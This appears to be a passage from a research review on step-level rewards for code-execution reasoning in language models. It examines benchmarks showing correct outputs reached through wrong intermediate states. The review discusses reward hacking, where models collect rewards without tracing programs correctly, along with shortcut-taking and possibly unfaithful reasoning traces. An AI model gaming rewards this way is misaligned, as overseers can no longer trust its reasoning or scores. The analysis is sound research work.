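The reward at anchor i, r_i, is 1 if the predicted line matches the interpreter's and 0 if it does not. A separate reward scores the final answer in the same way. Wang and colleagues' algorithm, Bi-Level GRPO, gives each anchor an advantage of its own. (In the conference abstract of *StepCodeReasoner*, for ICML 2026, its name is Dual-Granularity GRPO.)

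A_i = (r_i − μ_i) / σ_i + λ · r_i · (1 + f_i)

The first part is the usual GRPO advantage, except that μ_i and σ_i are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards at this one anchor. The second part, the shaping advantage, is computed within a single trace. f_i is the share of later anchors that the trace gets right, and it is zero at the last anchor. A wrong state therefore gets no shaping advantage, while a correct state gets more when the trace is right at more of the later anchors. Wang and colleagues set the weight λ to 0.3.

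The group of four traces from the previous section shows how the two rewards differ. Here is the search for the largest element again, without a loop and with a print after every assignment.

```python
def g(a, b, c, d):
    m = max(0, a)
    print(f'm: {m}')
    m = max(m, b)
    print(f'm: {m}')
    m = max(m, c)
    print(f'm: {m}')
    m = max(m, d)
    print(f'm: {m}')
    return m
```

For the inputs 3, 1, 4 and 2, the program prints 3, 3, 4 and 4. Suppose the first two of the four traces are valid. The third treats 1 as larger than 3 at the second assignment but still answers 4. The fourth gets every state right but miscopies the result as 3. As before, an outcome reward gives an advantage of +0.577 to each of the first three traces and −1.732 to the fourth. Bi-Level GRPO gives the following advantages.

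| Trace | States | Answer | Anchor 1 | Anchor 2 | Anchor 3 | Anchor 4 | Answer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two valid traces | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 4 | +0.60 | +1.177 | +0.60 | +0.30 | +0.577 |
| False comparison | 3, 1, 4, 4 | 4 | +0.50 | −1.732 | +0.60 | +0.30 | +0.577 |
| Copying error | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 3 | +0.60 | +1.177 | +0.60 | +0.30 | −1.732 |

The third trace now gets an advantage of −1.732 at the second state, where it went wrong, and the fourth trace gets a positive advantage there. At the other anchors, all four traces match the interpreter, so the first part of the formula is zero and only the shaping part is left. Unlike the ordinary GRPO advantage, the shaping part stays positive even when every trace in a group is entirely correct.

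The outcome reward still affects the states. Wang and colleagues apply the answer's advantage to the probability of the whole trace, including its printed lines. If the two terms count equally, the false second state totals −1.732 + 0.577 = −1.155, so training discourages it less strongly. The correct second state in the trace with the copying error totals 1.177 − 1.732 = −0.555, so training discourages it too, because of a later mistake. The prose between the printed lines has no reward of its own, and Wang and colleagues suggest that a learned scorer could supervise it in future.

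One of Wang and colleagues' worked cases shows that a trace can earn most of the reward despite wrong states. The program transforms several strings and has six anchors, with each state worth 0.16 and the answer worth 1. The trace gets the first three states right, then misapplies Python's method for capitalising a string, misapplies another method on the next line, and copies both errors into the return value. Its final answer is nevertheless correct, although it contradicts that return value, and the trace earns 1.48 out of 2. They may have composed the case as an illustration, since the trace refers to comparing its output with the expected answer, which the model would not have seen.

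### Stricter rewards, and states inside loops

*Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeThinker, a method that rewards the answer only if every state before it is correct. The model divides a program into blocks and writes down the values of all local variables after each one. It receives credit only for the blocks before its first error, and blocks with more branches count for more. With six blocks of equal weight, the trace that scored 1.48 out of 2 under Wang and colleagues' method would score 1 out of 4.

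This rule can also withhold credit from correct states. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, the model gets the first state wrong but the second, third and fifth right, because those values do not depend on the first. Wang and colleagues' reward credits the three correct states, whereas Qin and colleagues' would credit none.

Neither reward can detect an error inside a loop. Wang and colleagues forbid print statements there because the traces would become too long, and Qin and colleagues treat an outermost loop as a single block. For the original version of the example, which uses a loop, Wang and colleagues' rules allow only two anchors, the value of m after the loop and the return value, which are both 4. A trace that runs through 3, 1, 4, 4 matches both anchors and earns the same reward as a valid trace. Qin and colleagues claim that their mechanism completely solves reward hacking,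 in which a model collects rewards without doing the task as intended, but it can't do so for errors inside loops.

Wang and colleagues also discard programs that print more than 10 lines, which can happen when a function calls itself many times. CRUXEval programs have 3.2 anchors on average, so their reported step accuracy covers only a few states per program. It leaves out the values that change on every pass through a loop, which may well be the hardest to track.

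Tang and Ye's later work, *ExecVerify*, can check execution inside loops because it uses questions instead of print statements. A script records every line that the interpreter executes and all the variables, then turns the record into up to ten questions per program. One question might be which line follows a condition the third time the program evaluates it. Half of the reward depends on the output and half on the share of questions that the model answers correctly. The reward does not check the steps of the reasoning trace, so a model could in principle earn all of it after some faulty reasoning.

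### Step accuracy compared with final-answer accuracy

Wang and colleagues measured step accuracy at the anchors and compared it with final-answer accuracy. Their table, for CRUXEval's output prediction, gives these figures.

| Model | Step accuracy | Final-answer accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, without further training | 51.2% | 75.2% | 24.0 |
| CodeI/O | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 |
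| CodeReasoner | 63.5% | 85.6% | 22.1 |
| Supervised training plus outcome reward | 66.3% | 84.5% | 18.2 |
| StepCodeReasoner | 80.7% | 91.6% | 10.9 |

The fourth row is a model that learned the print format through supervised training and then received rewards only for its answers. Wang and colleagues take the table as confirmation that supervising only the answer leads to "right answer, wrong logic". But the two models trained with outcome rewards score 12 and 15 points higher on their steps than the original model, and the gap between steps and answers is largest in the original model. If these numbers are right, outcome rewards left many wrong steps in place but did not introduce them.

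The table does not show how many correct answers came with wrong steps, because some of the wrong steps could be in traces with wrong answers. It does put an upper limit on S_c, the step accuracy among programs with correct answers. If F is the share of correct answers and S is the overall step accuracy averaged per program, then S ≥ F · S_c, because traces with wrong answers contribute at least zero to S. Therefore S_c ≤ S/F. For CodeReasoner, step accuracy was at most 63.5/85.6, or 74%, among programs with correct answers.

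At least 26% of CodeReasoner's correct answers therefore came with at least one wrong state, because even a trace with every state wrong lowers the average only by its own share. If the faulty traces got half of their states wrong on average, the figure would be 52%. The last anchor normally shows the return value, which a consistent trace with a correct answer must get right. With three anchors per program, an overall average of 74% would then mean that the first two averaged only 61%.

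Assuming that the traces with wrong answers had perfect steps gives a lower limit of S_c ≥ (S − (1 − F))/F, or 57% for CodeReasoner. For StepCodeReasoner, the lower and upper limits are 79% and 88%. Its lower limit is above CodeReasoner's upper limit of 74%, so the program states in its traces with correct answers were more accurate than those in CodeReasoner's, however the errors were distributed.

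This assumes that both columns of the table come from the same runs, but they may not. The answer accuracies of 85.6% for CodeReasoner and 62.5% for CodeI/O match the scores Tang and colleagues published for programs without print statements, while step accuracy can only be measured on programs with them. If CodeReasoner answered, say, 75% of the questions correctly in the runs with print statements, the upper limit on its step accuracy would rise from 74% to 85%.

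Two other entries look like copying errors. The 84.5% for supervised training plus outcome reward matches that model's LiveCodeBench score in Wang and colleagues' ablation study, where its CRUXEval score is 88.0%. The 75.2% for the original 7-billion-parameter model matches the score of the 32-billion-parameter version in their main comparison. Tang and colleagues measured 61.0% for the smaller model, and *ExecVerify* gives the same figure. The smaller model's score varies with the prompt, and Qin and colleagues got up to 68.7%, but 75.2% would still be high.

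With 61.0% and 88.0% in their places, the limits are as follows.

| Model | Final-answer accuracy | Difference (points) | Step accuracy where the answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, without further training | 61.0% | 9.8 | 20–84% |
| CodeReasoner | 85.6% | 22.1 | 57–74% |
| Supervised training plus outcome reward | 88.0% | 21.7 | 62–75% |
| StepCodeReasoner | 91.6% | 10.9 | 79–88% |

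These corrections strengthen Wang and colleagues' case. With them, the gap between step accuracy and answer accuracy roughly doubles after training with outcome rewards, because answer accuracy improved much more. But step accuracy still rose, and the range for the original model is so wide that the steps behind its correct answers could have been more or less accurate than CodeReasoner's.

Formatting may also have lowered some models' scores. The original model and CodeReasoner never learned to predict printed lines in this format, and a correct value in the wrong format could count as a wrong state. Qin and colleagues found such an effect on final answers when they asked the original model to use their block format. It scored 61.0% on CRUXEval with instructions alone and 67.0% with one example. But the model with supervised training plus outcome reward had learned Wang and colleagues' print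 format and reached only 66.3% step accuracy, 2.8 points more than CodeReasoner. Formatting therefore probably explains only a small part of CodeReasoner's wrong states.

For the same reason, the most informative comparison in Wang and colleagues' table is between that model and StepCodeReasoner. Both learned the format, and they differed mainly in whether the states earned rewards. Rewarding the states raised step accuracy by 14.4 points. Wang and colleagues do not report step accuracy after supervised training alone, so we can't tell from the table whether the outcome reward made the steps more or less accurate.

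The REval questions about variable states offer indirect evidence. In Wang and colleagues' ablation study, accuracy on these questions rose from 58.2% after supervised training to 69.1% after adding the outcome reward. In Tang and colleagues' ablation study, it rose from 63.7% to 67.2%. *ExecVerify* reports an increase from 51.7% to 65.1% for a model that had no supervised training first. All three results suggest that the outcome reward made models better at working out program states. But models answer these questions directly, so the scores do not measure how many false states they write in their own traces.

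Even with Qin and colleagues' strict reward, the model still got many states wrong. They count the share of a program's blocks that a model completes correctly before its first error. The average share rose from 14.6% in the original model to 55.1% after all their training, while final-answer accuracy reached 82.6%. By the same reasoning as before, the average share for programs with correct answers was at most 67%. Their check requires all the local variables and the text of the block to match, so some of the failures may be trivial.

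### What rewarding the states adds

Three of these studies compare models that had the same supervised training and differed mainly in the reward. Qin and colleagues normally use a sampling method that continues from the best partial traces, so the figures here are for versions without it.

| Study | Test | Outcome reward | States rewarded too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | CRUXEval outputs | 88.0% | 91.6% |
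| | REval, variable states | 69.1% | 82.3% |
| | REval, next line | 53.2% | 63.1% |
| *ExecVerify* | CRUXEval outputs | 83.5% | 85.6% |
| | REval, variable states | 67.2% | 74.5% |
| | REval, next line | 51.4% | 73.0% |
| Qin and colleagues | CRUXEval outputs | 74.9% | 76.3% |

Rewarding the states improved output prediction by only 1 to 4 points, and this advantage may not be robust. When Qin and colleagues retrained both of Tang and Ye's methods in their own setup, CodeReasoner, which rewards the answer, scored 73.5% on CRUXEval output prediction, while ExecVerify, which rewards the states, scored 71.9%. In ExecVerify's original experiments, rewarding the states also lowered input prediction on CRUXEval from 84.3% to 81.0%.

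The improvements on questions about a program's execution are much larger, but they partly reflect practice on the same kinds of question. The ExecVerify researchers trained one version with rewards only for next-line questions and another with rewards only for variable questions. On REval, the first scored 74.7% on next-line questions but 68.8% on variable states, where the model trained on outputs alone scored 67.2%. The second scored 75.7% on variable states and 54.6% on next-line questions. Each reward mostly improved the skill it scored. An outcome reward also scores only one skill, which may explain why it did so little for next-line prediction.

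Wang and colleagues also tested StepCodeReasoner on the original programs, which have no added print statements, asking for the answer but not the printed states. Averaged over input and output prediction, its accuracy fell from 91.1% to 84.8% on CRUXEval and from 86.5% to 77.0% on LiveCodeBench. CodeReasoner scored 86.0% and 77.7%, so StepCodeReasoner's lead disappeared. Wang and colleagues conclude from StepCodeReasoner's scores without print statements that it has internalised how to execute code. The scores equally imply that its lead in final answers depends on having the print statements at test time, which show the model which values to compute. The print statements also lengthen its responses to about 470 tokens, compared with about 310 for CodeReasoner.

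It is unclear whether the model could still reason freely in this test. If it could not, 84.8% would be remarkably high, since the version of CodeReasoner without a trace scored only 53.8% on CRUXEval outputs and 54.5% on inputs. StepCodeReasoner would then hardly need its printed states to find the answer, and a valid trace from it could be unfaithful. If it could reason freely, its traces from this test would be the ones to compare with CodeReasoner's, because programs do not normally come with print statements chosen by GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues did not measure the step accuracy of those traces, so the 80.7% applies only to programs with anchors.

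## Correct outputs with wrong steps in released models

The step accuracies in the StepCodeReasoner table come from 7-billion-parameter models that researchers trained themselves. Companies' finished models are harder to examine because outsiders can't retrain them with a different reward and often can't read their traces. Researchers have had experts read the explanations these models give with their answers, checked whether simulated runs obey the logic of execution, and asked the models separate questions about program states. Their estimates of how often a correct output comes with wrong steps range from almost never to most of the time, and much of that variation comes from differences in how they measured it.

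### Experts reading the explanations

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, gave models the 479 LiveCodeBench programs, each with one input. The model had to complete an assertion with the program's output and explain its reasoning in at most 1,000 tokens. If the output was wrong, a script reported this and prompted the model again, for up to five rounds within five minutes. SemCoder and Mistral got only one attempt because they do not support a second round.

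People with strong programming backgrounds then read every reply that ended in the right output, without knowing which model wrote it. Each reply received three independent labels, and the experts settled disagreements afterwards. They called the reasoning sound only if it correctly described the branches taken and the values computed between input and output, and counted every other correct output as a guess based on flawed reasoning. The study's 2026 revision covers nine models. The last three columns are shares of each model's correct outputs.

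| Model | Correct outputs | Flawed reasoning | Sound at first attempt | Sound after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 | 100.0% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5% | 0.2% | 91.2% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (7B) | 62.6% | 10.3% | 81.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder (30B) | 50.5% | 3.0% | 95.4% | 1.6% |
| SemCoder (7B) | 48.0% | 16.1% | 83.9% | – |
| Llama3.2 (3B) | 38.6% | 55.1% | 25.9% | 18.9% |
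| GraniteCode (8B) | 34.9% | 43.1% | 43.1% | 13.8% |
| CodeGemma (7B) | 33.2% | 44.7% | 51.6% | 3.8% |
| Mistral (7B) | 32.6% | 50.0% | 50.0% | – |

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska say in summary that models trained for code reach correct outputs through flawed reasoning in 10% to 50% of cases, but the rate for Qwen3-Coder is 3.0%. The 0.2% rates for GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3 represent one program each.

One flawed reply, from Mistral, concerned a function that checks whether a string equals the first letters of a list of words. For the words "an" and "apple" and the string "a", the first letters make "aa", so the function returns False. Mistral answered False, but wrongly explained that the first letter of "apple" is not "a". The function can only return True or False, so Mistral had a good chance of answering correctly even with a wrong explanation.

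The experts read the models' explanations rather than their reasoning traces. The prompt's worked example shows only a completed assertion, and some models give their answer first and explain it afterwards. In one published reply, GPT-5.2 had to find the largest product of any group of numbers from [−4, −5, −4]. It answered 80, then correctly multiplied all three numbers in its explanation to get −80. After the script marked 80 as wrong, it gave the right answer, 20. An explanation that comes after the answer can't have produced it, and OpenAI and Google withhold whatever these models wrote beforehand. The result for GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3 therefore shows that when they got an output right, they could almost always explain the run correctly. This makes lucky guesses unlikely, but it doesn't show that their hidden traces were valid.

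The labels may also be too lenient. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska print several replies as examples of sound reasoning, and two of them contain errors. GraniteCode, tracing the same function about first letters, wrote that the first letters of "an" and "apple" are "an". Llama3.2, counting the whole numbers covered by the ranges 1 to 3 and 5 to 8, listed only six (1, 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8) but concluded that there were seven, which is the correct answer. Neither reply is valid in the sense used here, so the true share of flawed reasoning among the small models could be higher than the table shows.

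Both of these replies were second attempts, which points to a problem with the last column. GraniteCode first answered True. After the feedback that True was wrong, only False was left, and the model needed only an explanation that ended in False. The feedback also requires a script that has the correct output. It did help some models, especially Llama3.2, but the improvement combines better reasoning with the elimination of one answer. Feedback also raises GPT-5.2's reported accuracy. About 8.6% of its correct outputs came only after feedback, and its accuracy at the first attempt was at most about 89%.

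The developers of GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3 may also have trained them on LiveCodeBench's programs and answers, since the benchmark appeared in 2024 and the models came out at the end of 2025. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska raise the same contamination concern about Qwen3-Coder, although its score of 50.5% gives little sign that it memorized answers. The other six models are older than the benchmark.

### Rewriting a program without changing its behaviour

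A model that follows the execution of a program should give the same output when the code is rewritten without changing what it does. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska tested this with five rewrites. They applied one at a time, at a randomly chosen suitable place, and ran each new version to confirm that it still passed the original assertions. The examples below apply each rewrite to the earlier function that returns the largest element of a list.

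| Rewrite | What it changes | Effect on the largest-element function |
|---|---|---|
| Variable renaming | Replaces a name with a random string | `m` becomes, say, `kqZtLwPa` |
| Comparison mirroring | Exchanges the two sides of a comparison | `x > m` becomes `m < x` |
| Branch swapping | Negates a condition and exchanges the if and else blocks | Impossible, because there is no else block |
| Loop conversion | Turns a for loop into a while loop with an index | `while i < len(nums)` |
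| Loop unrolling | Moves the last one or two passes out of a while loop | See below |

After conversion and unrolling, the function looks like this.

```python
def f(nums):
    m = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(nums) - 1:
        if nums[i] > m:
            m = nums[i]
        i += 1
    if i < len(nums):
        if nums[i] > m:
            m = nums[i]
    return m
```

For [3, 1, 4, 2], the loop now handles 3, 1 and 4, and the lines after the loop handle 2. The values of m are the same as before. The following are the percentages of LiveCodeBench programs with a correct output for six of the nine models.

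| Model | Original | Renamed | Mirrored | Branches swapped | Loop converted | Loop unrolled | Unrolled ÷ original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 | 100.0 | 68.1 | 76.0 | 71.4 | 55.3 | 29.6 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1 | 98.5 | 81.0 | 78.3 | 72.4 | 29.0 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.6 | 76.6 | 58.5 | 50.7 | 49.1 | 18.4 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 50.5 | 54.7 | 44.1 | 33.2 | 37.8 | 15.4 | 0.30 |
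| SemCoder | 48.0 | 62.4 | 48.9 | 40.3 | 40.1 | 15.2 | 0.32 |
| Llama3.2 | 38.6 | 46.8 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 34.4 | 9.4 | 0.24 |

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that even the best models are fragile, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3 lost about 70 points when loops were unrolled. They also argue that larger models and more training data will not solve the problem, because language models lack formal constraints on what programs mean.

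The last column suggests a different explanation. After unrolling, all nine models kept about the same fraction of their original score, from 24% to 33%. On CRUXEval, which has different programs, the range was 25% to 32%. It would be strange for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and Gemini-3 to lose such a similar share of their scores, but this would make sense if the script could unroll a loop in only about 30% of the programs and the rest counted as failures. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska express each score as a percentage of the distinct programs in the benchmark, and they do not say how they counted programs that a rewrite could not change.

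If exactly 30% of the programs had a suitable loop, unrolling would have had almost no effect. GPT-5.2 would have been right on 97% of the unrolled programs (97.1% of the originals), Qwen2.5-Coder on 61% (62.6%) and Qwen3-Coder on 51% (50.5%). Branch swapping, comparison mirroring and loop conversion also need a particular kind of code, and their scores fell much further on CRUXEval, where many short string functions have no comparison or loop. GPT-5.2 scored 86.0% on the original CRUXEval programs and 42.2% after loop conversion.

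Renaming variables, which is possible in almost every program, did not hurt GPT-5.2. Its score rose from 97.1% to 98.5% on LiveCodeBench and from 86.0% to 87.0% on CRUXEval. Most of the other models improved more, which is odd because a random string is a less helpful name than `total` or `count`. The likely reason is that Orvalho and Kwiatkowska created up to two versions of each program for each type of rewrite. If a program counted as solved when the model got either version right, renaming gave the model two chances instead of one. The same effect may inflate another of their figures. SemCoder solved 48.0% of the original programs and, for another 36.5%, solved only a rewritten version. They interpret this as evidence that rewriting a program can help a model predict correctly, but with up to ten versions of each program, some of these extra successes are probably lucky.

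Gemini-3's fragility is harder to explain away. After variables were renamed, its score fell from 100% to 68.1% on LiveCodeBench and from 76.8% to 66.2% on CRUXEval. Gemini-3 solved 14.4% of the CRUXEval programs only after renaming, so it must have lost 25 points elsewhere, a third of its original correct answers. Loss of memorised answers might account for the fall on LiveCodeBench, but it can't account for the gains on CRUXEval. GPT-5.2 could also have seen the same benchmark in training, and its score did not fall in the same way. Whatever the cause, a model that had worked out every LiveCodeBench output by simulating the programs should not have lost a third of them when the variable names changed.

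One of the study's examples shows the same weakness in smaller models. A function starts with a set that contains 1 and adds numbers while the set has fewer than n elements. For n = 1, the loop never runs and the function returns 1. SemCoder traced this correctly. Qwen2.5-Coder entered the loop, added 2 and answered 3, then corrected itself after feedback. When Orvalho and Kwiatkowska renamed the set from `arr` to `eAJMfVcq`, both models answered wrongly. They report that neither model recovered in five rounds of feedback, but they also write in their description of the method that SemCoder could not take part in more than one round.

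### Simulated runs that break the logic of execution

Expert reading is slow, and Orvalho and Kwiatkowska did not extend it to CRUXEval because it has more programs. *Assessing Coherency and Consistency of Code Execution Reasoning by Large Language Models* (ICSE 2026) introduces a test called CES, in which a model simulates a program's run and predicts the variables along the way. CES checks whether the simulation is coherent, meaning that it obeys common-sense rules of execution, even if some of the predicted values are wrong.

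Coherence is therefore a weaker requirement than validity. The faulty running sum that ended in 11, for example, is coherent but invalid. If a model writes that a loop's condition is false and then enters the loop, its trace is incoherent, whatever the output. If that output is correct, the researchers treat it as suspicious, because the model may have taken a shortcut, made up part of the run or reproduced the answer from its training data.

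The researchers tested 16 models, including three reasoning models, on programs from HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. They found 81.42% of the simulations coherent. Of these, 46.92% led to the correct output and 53.08% to a wrong one, or about 38.2% and 43.2% of all simulations.

| Simulation | Output | Share of all simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent | Correct | 38.2% |
| Coherent | Wrong | 43.2% |
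| Incoherent | Correct or wrong | 18.6% |

The paper's abstract does not report how many incoherent runs reached the correct output. If all of them did, they would make up 18.6 of the 56.8 points, or 33% of the correct outputs. The true share is probably well below that, since an incoherent run is an unreliable way to reach an answer. The share of correct outputs with wrong steps could still be higher, because a coherent run can contain wrong values that cancel out or that the program discards.

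The most common outcome was a coherent run that ended in the wrong output. Models that fail in this way are at least trying to execute the program. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, which the researchers count among the frontier models, were the least coherent, mostly because of what the researchers call natural language shortcuts. HumanEval functions have descriptive names, so a model may answer from what a function is supposed to do instead of following its code. A strong model has more to gain from this, because its guess about the function's purpose is usually right. (Researchers have also put false comments and hints in the code to provoke such shortcuts on purpose.)

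The researchers then compared each model's performance on different inputs to the same program. They grouped the inputs by the path they take through its branches and loops, and rated each model's consistency as strong, weak or random. Consistency was random in 48.87% of the results and weak in 45.37%, which leaves about 6% strong. A model that can correctly simulate a path for one input should usually be able to do so for another, so these results suggest that success often depends on the particular input, even when the simulation is coherent.

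### Separate questions about program states

In *CoRE*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) ask about program states directly. Their benchmark covers 60 problems from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench. Seven models wrote solutions to a larger pool of problems, and the researchers kept 255 solutions that passed the tests, contained enough branching and differed sufficiently in wording. This left about 4.3 solutions per problem, with an average of 7.8 test inputs. The researchers then recorded runs of the programs and had five models write questions, called probes, about the recorded states. Experts removed unsuitable probes, leaving 243.

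For each problem P, two scores matter. Strict output consistency, I(P), is 1 if the model predicts the right output for every implementation and every test input, and 0 otherwise. Process fidelity, W(P), is the share of the problem's probes that the model answers correctly. Their product is the reasoning consistency score:

RCS(P) = I(P) · W(P)

A problem has about 33 output questions on average. If a model answers 32 of 33 correctly and gets three of four probes right, I is 0, W is 0.75 and the RCS is 0. If it also answered the last output question correctly, the RCS would be 0.75. The published scores are averages over all problems. Gao and colleagues compared a direct prompt, which asks only for the answer, with a chain-of-thought prompt, which includes worked examples and asks the model to execute the program step by step.

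| Model | Outputs, direct | Probes, direct | Outputs, chain of thought | Probes, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.62 | 18.96 | 87.91 | 64.93 |
| o3 | 83.52 | 9.73 | 82.42 | 67.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.97 | 62.93 | 34.07 | 63.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.04 | 67.95 | 64.84 | 64.76 |
| Claude-4.5 | 65.93 | 62.40 | 68.13 | 64.23 |
| Claude-3.7 | 12.09 | 61.90 | 56.04 | 63.00 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 41.76 | 27.73 | 51.65 | 64.74 |
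| Qwen-3 | 5.49 | 9.38 | 12.09 | 18.90 |

Gao and colleagues say a model shows superficial execution when it gives correct outputs without correctly reasoning about the intermediate states. Their main evidence is GPT-5's direct scores. They infer that the model relies on shortcuts instead of following the program.

Output accuracy also varied across implementations of the same problem. DeepSeek-R1, prompted directly, predicted the correct output for 84.43% of a problem's implementations on average, but it got all of them right on only 32.97% of the problems. Most model families also did best on code written by their own family. Claude models averaged 94.12% on Claude's code and 85.84% on Qwen's. The effect was small for OpenAI's models, which averaged 98.18% on OpenAI's code and at least 96.80% on every other family's. These differences are stronger evidence than the loop rewrites that a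 program's form affects the model's answer, because every implementation here exists and counts toward the scores.

### Problems with the probes

GPT-5's 18.96% is weak evidence of superficial execution. Gao and colleagues ask each probe in a separate exchange from the output questions, so a wrong answer to a probe does not show that the trace that produced the output contained a wrong step. The model may have traced the program correctly when it predicted the output but misread the probe.

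GPT-5 and o3 write a hidden reasoning trace whether or not the prompt asks for one, so asking them to reason step by step hardly changed their output scores, and o3's fell slightly. But the same request raised GPT-5's probe score from 19% to 65% and o3's from 10% to 68%. If the models had been executing the programs badly under the direct prompt, their output scores under that prompt should have been lower too.

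On the probes that involve logic, GPT-5 scored 25.00% under the direct prompt and o3 scored 10.48%. Some of these probes ask whether a condition is true or false, and guessing would get about half of those right. Others have more than two possible answers, but with scores this low, it looks more like the models misunderstood the question than failed to track the program.

The prompt may be responsible. Gao and colleagues print the prompts for output questions, but not for the probes. The direct prompt for outputs tells the model to complete an assertion about what the function returns. If they reused that format for the probes, a model could easily have given the return value instead of the requested state. An example in ZJUSig's *CoRE*, the repository that contains the released data, shows how different the two can be. The function counts the digit 7 in the numbers below 10,000 that are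 divisible by 11 or 13, and returns 639. The probe asks for the count just after the loop has processed 77, which is 2. A model that answered 639 would have failed the probe despite executing the program correctly.

That probe clearly identifies the moment it refers to, but others are vaguer. Gao and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with a question about "step 22", a number from the log of the recorded run, so the model would need to know what the log counts as a step. The numbering is hard to reconstruct even for the log in the instructions for the question-writing models. That log shows a loop that tests a condition on each pass, and the second test appears as step 5, but it would be step 4 if each line that Python executes counted as one step.

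The other worked example has a different flaw, which is that its probe can be misread. A program adds up the numbers in a table row by row and leaves a row when it reaches −1. The probe reads, in part, "Given the input row [10, -1, 5]", and asks for the total when the program leaves that row. The reference answer is 16, because an earlier row had already contributed 6, but someone who took the row to be the whole input would answer 10. The models that wrote the probes had the complete log, so they could easily overlook such gaps. Five experts spent about 110 hours checking the benchmark and agreed closely on the probes (Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but they concentrated on whether the answers were logically correct and the questions varied.

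Ambiguous probes would put a ceiling on scores however well a model executes code, and the published scores look like that. Gao and colleagues ran eight models with five prompting methods each, for 40 probe scores. Excluding Qwen-3 and the direct prompts for GPT-5, o3 and Gemini-2.5, the remaining 32 scores all lie between 59% and 71%. Over the same 32 combinations, strict output consistency, the share of problems on which a model got every output right, varies from 12% to 88%. It is hard to believe that Claude-3.7, at 12%, knew the intermediate states about as well as GPT-5, at 88%.

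Because I is either 0 or 1, dividing the average RCS by the average I gives the average probe score on the problems where the model got every output right. The rest of the overall probe score must come from the other problems. The results for the chain-of-thought prompt are as follows.

| Model | Probes right, where all outputs were right | Probes right, on the other problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63% | 76% |
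| o3 | 66% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65% | 65% |
| Claude-3.7 | 67% | 58% |

If the probes measured the ability to execute these programs, the middle column should be higher. In this table, it is higher only for Claude-3.7 and, by a small margin, Qwen-3. GPT-5 and o3 did worse on the probes for problems where their outputs were perfect, although they had few other problems to compare with. Defenders of the superficial execution account could say this supports their view, since a model can get the output right without getting the states right. But they would have to explain why models get the states right more often on the problems where they fail.

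The published scores also do not match the benchmark's description. The benchmark is described as having 60 problems, and Gao and colleagues say they averaged three runs, so every strict score should be a multiple of 1/180. GPT-5's 84.62% is instead 77/91, and all the other strict scores are multiples of 1/91 too. The scores for the four types of probe fit totals of 54, 124, 154 and 75 probes, but the paper gives 77, 178, 185 and 97. The released data do not resolve the discrepancy, because they contain 60 problems and 243 probes. The scores may come from an earlier version of the benchmark with more problems and fewer probes, in which case nobody can tell how many of the faulty probes the experts had removed by then.

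GPT-5's steps may still be invalid, but CoRE's probe scores can't be used to measure how often. Chen and colleagues use more precise checkpoints than CoRE does. They modify the program so that it prints the requested variables and stops at a fixed iteration, then give the model the modified program. In one case, a program scans a string of 1,002 characters, and the model must give the values of three variables just before iteration 502. This removes the need to guess what counts as a step. State scores on their benchmark varied widely between models, so there was no obvious ceiling.

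Even there, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on states than on outputs, which doesn't prove that it skipped the execution. In the string example, the program prints one number, while the state question asks for that number and two others, and a single error makes the whole answer wrong. As Chen and colleagues point out, a model may also reach the output without simulating the run, by deriving a formula or recognising a known algorithm.

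### A wrong verdict can spoil correct states

Gao and colleagues also tested one and two rounds of RHDA, a method in which the model receives feedback on its answer and revises its reasoning. It considerably raised strict output consistency for the weaker models. DeepSeek-R1, for example, went from 32.97% with the direct prompt to 70.33% with one round and 72.53% with two. Probe scores hardly changed, and R1's were 62.93%, 65.29% and 64.49% in the same order.

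The second round lowered the probe score for four of the eight models. Gao and colleagues traced this to mistaken feedback. The feedback depends only on the output, so a superficial difference in the result can make a correct answer count as wrong. The model then looks for an error in correct reasoning. In the largest-element example, suppose a model writes the correct states 3, 3, 4 and 4 and answers 4, but the feedback marks 4 as wrong. To reach another answer, the model has to change a correct state, for instance by deciding that 4 is not greater than 3, so the feedback leads to both an invalid trace and a wrong answer.

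Gao and colleagues write that models "readily revise" correct steps in this situation, but they do not count how often this happened. The drops in probe scores were between 0.8 and 2.2 points, which could easily be noise, and GPT-5's score rose by 9.4 points in the second round. The mechanism is still plausible. It is the reverse of what happened in Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's experiment, where the verdict was always correct. In both cases the model was told only whether its output was right, not which step to change. GraniteCode changed True to False and gave a wrong reason for it. If the verdict had been wrong, the same readiness to comply would have led it to abandon a correct answer.

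### Comparing models with and without reasoning training

None of these studies isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. In Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's comparison, the reasoning models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3, gave far fewer flawed explanations than the small open models, but they are also much larger and newer and may have seen the test programs. Qwen3-Coder, which does not write a separate reasoning trace, gave almost as few flawed explanations among its correct answers. Evidently a model can explain its correct outputs well without that kind of training.

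CES found a different result, with DeepSeek-R1 among the least coherent models. But so was GPT-4, which was not trained with outcome rewards, and the researchers attribute the incoherence to shortcuts that either kind of model can take.

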